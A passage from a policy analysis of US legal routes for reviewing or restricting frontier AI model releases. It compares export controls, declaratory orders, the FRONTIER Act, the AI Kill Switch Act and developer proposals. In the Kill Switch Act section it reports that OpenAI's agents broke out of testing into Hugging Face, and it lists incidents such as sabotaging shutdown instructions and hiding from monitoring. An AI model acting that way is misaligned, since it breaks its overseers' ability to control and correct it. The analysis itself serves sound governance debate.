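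Trump went further with Executive Order 13891, *Promoting the Rule of Law Through Improved Agency Guidance Documents* (2019). It called for at least 30 days of public comment on most guidance classed as significant and a searchable website for each agency's guidance. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) reports that most of the 32 departments and agencies that had adopted procedures under the order wrote new rules under Biden to eliminate them. An agency can still follow the same steps voluntarily.

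The bulletin and the 2019 order both exempted military matters, but not guidance on exporting non-defence goods and services. Both would therefore probably have applied to Commerce Department guidance on selling commercial models abroad, but not to NSA guidance on its cyber threshold.

Public comments and agency replies take months, so guidance would come too late for a model about to launch. Guidance could make the next few releases more predictable, but it could also pressure developers. The Office of Management and Budget gave the example of an agency that promises fast-track treatment for one kind of behaviour and a slow, uncertain process for everything else. Commerce could do this by offering quick export licences to developers that had submitted their models for testing. If officials applied such a policy automatically, it would start to resemble OSHA's inspection programme, which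 a court struck down for lack of public comment.

### A declaratory order

An agency can usually depart from its own guidance, so a company that relies on it takes a risk. A declaratory order is firmer, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency issue one "to terminate a controversy or remove uncertainty" (5 U.S.C. § 554(e)).

The procedure for a declaratory order usually begins when a company describes its plans and asks how the law applies to them. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends in *Declaratory Orders* (2015) that the agency at least give notice and allow some form of comment. The order then binds the agency and the company on the facts it assumes, without imposing a penalty. The agency can change its position later, but only in a new proceeding and with an adequate explanation. Courts can review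 an order or a refusal to issue one, though agencies have a lot of freedom to refuse.

A developer would probably most want a declaratory order on whether giving foreigners access to a hosted model is an export. But the U.S. Code exempts export controls from parts of the APA that include section 554, which provides for such orders. Commerce can issue advisory opinions instead, as it did on remote software, but a developer could not challenge them under the APA.

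CAISI could not use a declaratory order to certify a model as safe, because it has no law to apply. The NSA could declare that a model was above its threshold, but under EO 14409 this would not change the developer's legal duties. A declaratory order might work for a narrower question under another law, such as whether the FTC would consider a developer's planned description of its safeguards misleading.

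Agencies have long been reluctant to issue these orders. *Emily Bremer*, a Federal News Network interview with a law professor who had been the Administrative Conference's research chief, attributes this reluctance to the orders' supposed finality and agencies' fear of judicial review. In 2015 the Administrative Conference could tell agencies that judges usually deferred to such orders, but *Loper Bright* has since weakened that incentive to issue them. Even an agency that accepts a petition can put pressure on a company by taking months to answer, and the company may have to reveal its plans to competitors in the meantime.

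### A published export classification

If officials think they must restrict a model's export, they could publish the restriction instead of writing to one company. Mayer Brown suggested using the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items that warrant control but don't yet have an entry on the export control list.

The rules for controlling an item are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012). BIS must get the agreement of the Defense and State departments. It must also conclude that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. Industry advisers on its technical committees review the draft. The control takes effect only after BIS publishes a description of the item in the Federal Register, and it then applies to every exporter.

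A classification lasts one year. BIS can renew it for a second and third year if the government has proposed an international control, and for longer if a senior Commerce official finds that national security or foreign policy requires it. In January 2020, for example, BIS listed software for automating the analysis of geospatial imagery. It renewed the control twice, for a total of three years (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*, 2022).

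This would have improved on the June letter. Two other departments would have had to agree. BIS would have considered licence applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The 2012 rule also requires no licence for Canada, so Legion's developers there could have kept using Fable.

Listing a model under export controls would not settle whether using a hosted model is an export. A company cannot contest the listing through the Bureau of Industry and Security's ordinary appeals process. Officials could also describe the item so precisely that only one company's model fits, or threaten to list a model unless its developer delays the release.

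Publication also conflicts with the government's wish to keep its cyber threshold secret. De Mooy noted that export rules have long used public thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption keys, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. BIS could similarly publish a rough threshold so that developers know when to expect closer testing. A threshold based only on computing power would be a poor choice, because further training that uses relatively little computing power can make a model much more capable without pushing it over the threshold.

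### Separating the tester from the standard-setter

None of these forms makes the underlying test more reliable. The Federation of American Scientists criticised the NSA Director's double role under EO 14409, and in October it proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

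Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The proposal copies FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before agencies use them. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. Officials could limit the delay by having the centres check the benchmark before any model arrives, so that only checking the individual result would count against the 30 days.

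The centres would be less independent of the government than of developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay them. An assessor that hopes to renew its contract may be reluctant to say that the NSA's test is wrong. A centre sponsored by another department would be a better check, as would a public count of how often the assessors disagreed with the NSA.

The Federation also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water utility, for instance, might qualify because it runs essential control systems and can keep the model secure. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access in August, and worried that researchers and smaller firms would never manage to negotiate access. With published criteria, a rejected utility could at least show that it met them. Officials would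 still have to choose among qualified applicants, so they could favour a cooperative developer's customers unless they also gave reasons for their choices.

### What a disclaimer can change

The report, the request and the guidance would all include a statement that the developer need not comply. The bulletin's model disclaimer describes guidance as an agency's "current thinking" and says readers can use another approach that satisfies the law. But Trump's 2019 order warned that even with a disclaimer, guidance "may carry the implicit threat of enforcement action". The events of June 2026 give developers good reason to agree, since a disclaimer does not remove the Commerce Department's power to require a licence.

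Still, a disclaimer can change a developer's decision if it is believable enough. In the earlier invented example, waiting 30 days cost $300 million and a shutdown cost $3 billion, so refusing to wait made sense only if the chance of a shutdown was below 10%. Suppose the developer puts that chance at 20%. If a disclaimer lowers its estimate to 15%, refusing has an expected cost of $450 million, so the developer will still wait. If the disclaimer lowers the estimate to 5%, the expected cost falls to $150 million and refusing makes sense.

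The estimate would fall much more if the Commerce Secretary signed than if CAISI did, because CAISI cannot promise anything on the Secretary's behalf. But even the Secretary could not responsibly promise never to restrict a model, because later tests might reveal a serious danger. At most, he could promise not to treat the refusal itself as a reason to restrict it. If he then imposed a licence requirement, he would say he was responding to the danger, and the developer would have to prove otherwise.

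A written record would help with that proof. Suppose an official asks for two weeks to finish testing a model's ability to attack web browsers, and the developer refuses. If an export letter arrives the next day and cites foreign spies instead, a judge can see from the record that the reason has changed. The record would also help customers, who otherwise struggle to show that officials caused a delay.

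Yet the same record could make coercion harder to prove. An official could write that the developer is free to refuse, threaten it by phone, and later cite the letter as evidence that the delay was voluntary. The Supreme Court looked past polite letters in the NRA's case only because the NRA could describe a private meeting in detail. A log should therefore cover calls and meetings as well as letters, and developers should be able to add their own account.

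Proof of coercion that emerges in a lawsuit may also come years too late to save a launch, but an inspector general or a congressional committee could read a log within days. Neither could order officials to withdraw a request, but either could ask about it while the model was still on hold.

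## Proposals for a statute on findings and release restrictions

Better procedures for reports and requests would still leave the government without a power designed to stop a dangerous model. Rasser treats the evaluator and the authority to act on its findings as separate problems and wants Congress to create both. Without that authority, officials alarmed by a finding will use a tool meant for something else, such as export controls. The evaluator is also needed because officials could otherwise use the authority to act on a warning that nobody has checked. American law already separates evaluation from the authority to act in accident investigation and combines them in drug trials.

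### Accident investigators who can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It is independent of the Transportation Department, and no more than three of its five members can belong to one political party. It can recommend a new safety rule but cannot make one. Under 49 U.S.C. 1135, the Transportation Secretary must reply to a recommendation in writing within 90 days, giving either a timetable for adopting it or reasons for refusing. The public can read both the recommendation and the reply.

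The NTSB's reports have very little legal effect. Lawyers cannot use them as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, and in *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015) the D.C. Circuit refused to review a report on a plane crash because it had no legal consequences. If Congress gave CAISI's reports the same protection, a hospital suing a developer over a cyberattack could not cite one as evidence. Evaluators could write more freely, but developers would lose one good reason to take the reports' warnings seriously.

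This system can be slow. The board spent decades urging railways to install equipment that automatically stops a train before a collision. Congress required it only in 2008, after a head-on crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people. For AI, Congress could shorten the 90-day deadline to a few days. It would also have to decide who must reply, because the NTSB's deadline binds the department but not an airline or a manufacturer. If the Commerce Secretary had to answer every CAISI recommendation in public, people would at least know whether CAISI had recommended the June shutdown.

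### Drug trials that can start after 30 days

Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it sends the FDA its plans and existing safety data. Under 21 C.F.R. 312.40, the trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives them unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The company does not have to wait for a go-ahead, whereas OpenAI waited for one with GPT-5.6.

A separate rule, 21 C.F.R. 312.42, lists the grounds for a hold, which for the earliest trials include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. The FDA can also impose a hold when it has too little information to judge the risk, so a company gains nothing by leaving gaps in its data. FDA officials normally try to resolve a problem with the company first, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. They can impose a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company sends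 a complete response, they have 30 days to lift the hold or explain why they are keeping it.

If the FDA misses its initial deadline, the trial can start. But once a hold is in place, the company has to wait for permission to resume, even if the FDA's answer is late. The same rule for AI would therefore protect developers much better before a launch than after one.

An early drug trial, however, typically involves a few dozen volunteers who know the risks, and the company needs separate approval to sell the drug. A frontier model can reach millions of people on its first day. Congress could account for this difference by letting a developer release a model to trusted partners by default after 30 days, with a further period before the public launch.

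### Rasser's review agency

Rasser would build a new agency around CAISI, with its own statute and protected funding. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, publish written findings and have a third party validate the results. He expects most of this to overlap with the testing developers already do.

Under Rasser's proposal, the agency could respond to a credible and acute threat by starting a 72-hour emergency review and then ordering a temporary restriction. It would have to give the developer a full written determination within 30 days. Three days is very little time to test a frontier model, but the evaluators would only check a specific claim against results they already had from the earlier review.

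The remedy would depend on the danger:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would patch the flaw and monitor use.
- For a moderate increase in what a malicious user could do, it would narrow access and keep better logs.
- For a high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass, the agency would impose temporary restrictions and require a fix.
- For an acute national security threat, it would issue an emergency order and start a classified review.

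These steps would have given officials more choices in June, but someone would still have had to decide whether the flaw in Fable 5 was a narrow jailbreak or something worse. Under Rasser's plan, the government would have to prove its case with an independently validated finding, and a restriction would lapse if officials missed a deadline. He does not say how strong the proof must be.

The Center for American Progress also supports a temporary power to restrict models, and accepts that another administration might have acted as Trump's did in June. It wants disclosure and court review to be mandatory whichever legal authority officials use, so that they could not avoid these safeguards by going back to export controls. It does not propose a time limit or a standard of proof.

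The Center also suggests that Congress might override a restriction. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress could do this only by passing a law, which the president could veto.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill before the U.S. Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create evaluators and an authority to act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

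The evaluators would be private organisations licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. An evaluator that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

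The Secretary could then restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The risk must be of a single incident in which the model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

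It is unclear how this definition would have applied to Fable, because security experts said rival models gave similar help. One clause covers only weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", but another excludes information only if people can get it from a source other than this kind of AI model.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue provisional and final orders. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding each time.

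At the hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" and give the developer everything he relied on. The bill makes no express exception for classified evidence, so on its face developers would get more evidence than the *Ralls* ruling requires. Every order must also state what would end it. Anthropic could not easily work that out in June because officials' explanations changed.

#### Gaps in the safeguards

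However, the decision is only loosely tied to the evaluators. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The department must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, so a Secretary who published none could skip the assessment.

The bill also bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. An 18-day shutdown like the one in June could therefore begin and end without a judge deciding whether the evidence supported it. The bill preserves claims that the emergency power is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly preserve a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a critic. The department would have to notify Congress of a provisional order within three days, but it would not have to publish the order.

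#### A ban on other routes

The bill's exclusivity clause is its most important part for dealing with informal pressure. Under the clause, any federal official, including the president, could take an action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using the emergency power. A developer could sue to stop any such action taken outside that power.

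Read literally, the clause could cover a telephone call asking a developer to delay a launch, even if the official made no threat. The developer could then avoid much of the argument over whether the call was persuasion or coercion. But the bill makes an unauthorised action "unenforceable", which would have little effect on a request that nobody could enforce anyway. Only the developer could use the special right to sue, and developers have been reluctant to sue. Officials could also avoid the clause by giving another reason. Lutnick's June letter, for example, cited foreign military intelligence, and he could argue that the danger was serious but not catastrophic or imminent.

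*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, also objects that the bill would override frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It criticises the bill for not protecting whistleblowers, who could lose their jobs for reporting a danger.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A second House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), deals with models that have already caused trouble. It would require large developers to be able to slow down, restrict or shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

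The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes a power over any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm". The text on Lieu's website is narrower because it requires the Secretary to determine that a listed incident "has occurred". The list includes sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

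A report that users can get past a model's safeguards would not qualify. The Hugging Face attack itself might not qualify either, because the list excludes conduct during structured testing. The sponsors could answer that the attack left the test environment when it reached another company's computers, but the text should make that clear.

A developer could petition the Secretary within 48 hours of an order. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would automatically fail and the order would remain in force. The bill sets no end date for an order, and it requires a report to Congress but no statement of reasons to the developer. But it is more favorable to developers than the FRONTIER Act in letting them ask the D.C. Circuit to review an order at once, without waiting for a second decision.

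### What the developers propose

OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's plan would let the government block a model's release, while OpenAI's would not let the evaluator do so. The Institute also found that OpenAI's plan explains how to override state laws in much more detail than how to measure danger or choose assessors.

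Under one of several options in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), an agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing risk report, an unqualified evaluator, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not restrict a model based on its own view of the danger. This would make it harder to restrict a model for political reasons, but it would also prevent officials from acting if a developer's chosen evaluator missed something that the NSA had found. Anthropic recognised the risk of "evaluator shopping" and suggested that the government could assign evaluators at random in important cases.

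In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had written for lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes thresholds in the draft that are very close to the FRONTIER Act's. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other part of the government could suspend the model.

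Amodei added a different kind of restriction in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed five principles for legislation, which he called "an early outline":

- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- evaluators embedded in companies
- a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors
- government involvement in setting the pace of frontier development

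He still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. The wait would restrict a model's use inside the company, perhaps long before customers knew about it. Informal pressure at that stage would be even harder for outsiders to detect than a delayed launch, so a statute would need to cover requests about training and internal use as well as release.

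### How the proposals compare

The tables use Anthropic's October draft, which is more specific than the November outline.

| Proposal | Who makes the finding | Who decides | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB model | The safety board | Transportation Department | No fixed standard |
| Clinical hold | FDA | FDA | Unreasonable and significant risk, or too little information to judge it |
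| Rasser's agency | The agency, with outside validation | The agency | An independently validated finding |
| Center for American Progress | Not specified | The executive branch | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed evaluators or the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, with "adequate evidence" at a hearing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Homeland Security Secretary | A listed incident has occurred |
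| Anthropic's October draft | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge | Potential for at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

| Proposal | Time limit | Reasons | Review | If the government misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB model | 90 days to reply | Required for a refusal | None for the board's findings | Nothing automatic |
| Clinical hold | 30 days before a trial starts, and 30 to answer a company's response | In writing within 30 days | Appeal within the FDA, then court | A new trial can start, but an existing hold continues |
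| Rasser's agency | 30-day review, or 72 hours in an emergency and 30 days for a full determination | In writing | Court | The restriction lapses |
| Center for American Progress | Temporary, with no stated length | Mandatory disclosure | Court, and possibly Congress | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | In writing | Hearing, then court after a final order | A provisional order lapses by day 45 |
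| AI Kill Switch Act | None for the order | Report to Congress | Petition to the Secretary, and the D.C. Circuit | The petition fails and the order continues |
| Anthropic's October draft | 72 hours for the evaluator's report | Evidence presented in court | A judge decides before any restriction | No restriction without a ruling |

### A reported flaw, day by day

Suppose a security firm tells the government on day 0 that users can trick a popular model into writing working attack code. Government evaluators reproduce the flaw by day 3, and the developer has a repair ready on day 10. The example applies each system's rules to a model that is already public and assumes that the clinical hold covers the whole model.

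| Day | Recommendation only | Clinical hold | Rasser's emergency track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evaluators begin checking the claim | Officials call the developer to discuss it | The 72-hour review begins |
| 3 | They recommend limiting the model's cyber functions; the developer can refuse | Officials suspend the model by telephone and briefly explain why | The agency restricts the cyber functions but leaves the rest available |
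| 10 | The developer installs the repair, if it agrees that there is a problem | The developer submits the repair and waits | The developer submits the repair and waits |
| 33 | No deadline | Written reasons are due | A written determination is due, or the restriction lapses |
| 40 | No deadline | An answer about the repair is due, but the hold continues without one | No restriction remains unless the agency has justified it |
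| 93 | The responsible department must reply to the recommendation | No deadline | No deadline |

If officials approve the repair on day 14, the clinical hold and Rasser's restriction each last 11 days. At the invented rate of $20 million a day used earlier, a full suspension would cost the developer $220 million. A restriction on cyber functions alone would presumably cost far less. The FDA can also impose a partial hold, so an AI agency that copied its rules would not have to shut down the whole model.

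The results differ more if officials take until day 40 to check the repair. The full suspension would then last 37 days and cost $740 million, and it could last longer if officials missed that date. Under Rasser's plan, the restriction would end on day 33 unless the agency had issued its determination. That protects a developer whose repair works, but if the repair fails, attackers regain access to the model because the agency was slow. This is a serious risk when the agency has as few staff as CAISI.

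A recommendation does the least harm if the alarm is false, but it also gives the least protection if the danger is real. A cooperative developer would fix the flaw by day 10, but one that disagreed could leave the model unchanged past day 93. Under Rasser's emergency track, attackers can still use a real flaw for three days while the agency checks it.

### Whether Congress should create a gate

The R Street Institute comes closest to opposing any gate on model release. It argues that all software has flaws that need patching, and that officials who can switch off a model will have a "standing policy tool" to use against any company that becomes inconvenient. A statute could limit that power, but a future administration might read the limits loosely.

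If Congress does nothing, officials keep the export power they used in June. Rozenshtein concluded that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress must set proper standards and a process. Even someone who opposes any government control over releases would need a law removing officials' existing powers.

The Cato Institute criticized the June shutdown but wants Congress to pass a governance framework. It judged the shutdown by principles that could also apply to a bill: people should be able to learn the rules and plan around them, and officials should act only where they clearly have authority and treat similar cases alike. The FRONTIER Act would do reasonably well on authority but less well on openness, because a developer's customers might never see a provisional order. Anthropic's June framework would expressly require officials to hold equally capable models to the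 same standards.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

Another objection is that the leading developers want strict rules because they can afford them and smaller rivals can't. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) anticipated this accusation in June, and Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

The bills' thresholds weaken the charge. A start-up would not have to hire an evaluator under the FRONTIER Act until it had billions of dollars in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI. But large developers could still gain influence over the evaluators. Under Anthropic's October draft, a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence, which would be hard to verify.

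Rasser replies that the June shutdown was itself a kind of capture, since it began with a private report from a competitor to a cabinet secretary. He would fund the agency through Congress instead of industry fees, give its leaders fixed and staggered terms, have several evaluators compete, and require Congress to renew the agency periodically. These measures would make capture harder but could not rule it out, because the people who understand frontier models best often work for the companies that make them.

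#### Prior restraint

If courts treat a model's release as speech, a statute that lets officials delay it could be an unconstitutional prior restraint. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is the best guide to the procedure such a law would need. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have approved it, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the system had too few safeguards. The Court held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court and prove the case. The censor could hold the film back only briefly before then, and the court had to rule promptly.

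Anthropic's October draft comes closest to this standard because it would require the government to persuade a judge before stopping a release. Rasser's plan would allow court review but does not specify who would have to start the case. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day period without ordinary court review looks hardest to defend. Courts have required fewer safeguards for licensing rules that are unrelated to the content of speech, so a law aimed only at what a model can do might survive without all of them. The clinical-hold rules offer little guidance here because they regulate drugs rather than speech.

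### Prospects in Congress

Both House bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers and may push for AI legislation, but the White House could be unreceptive, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

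In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the Senate's own version with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophe. It would also let the government block some models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, and they were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.
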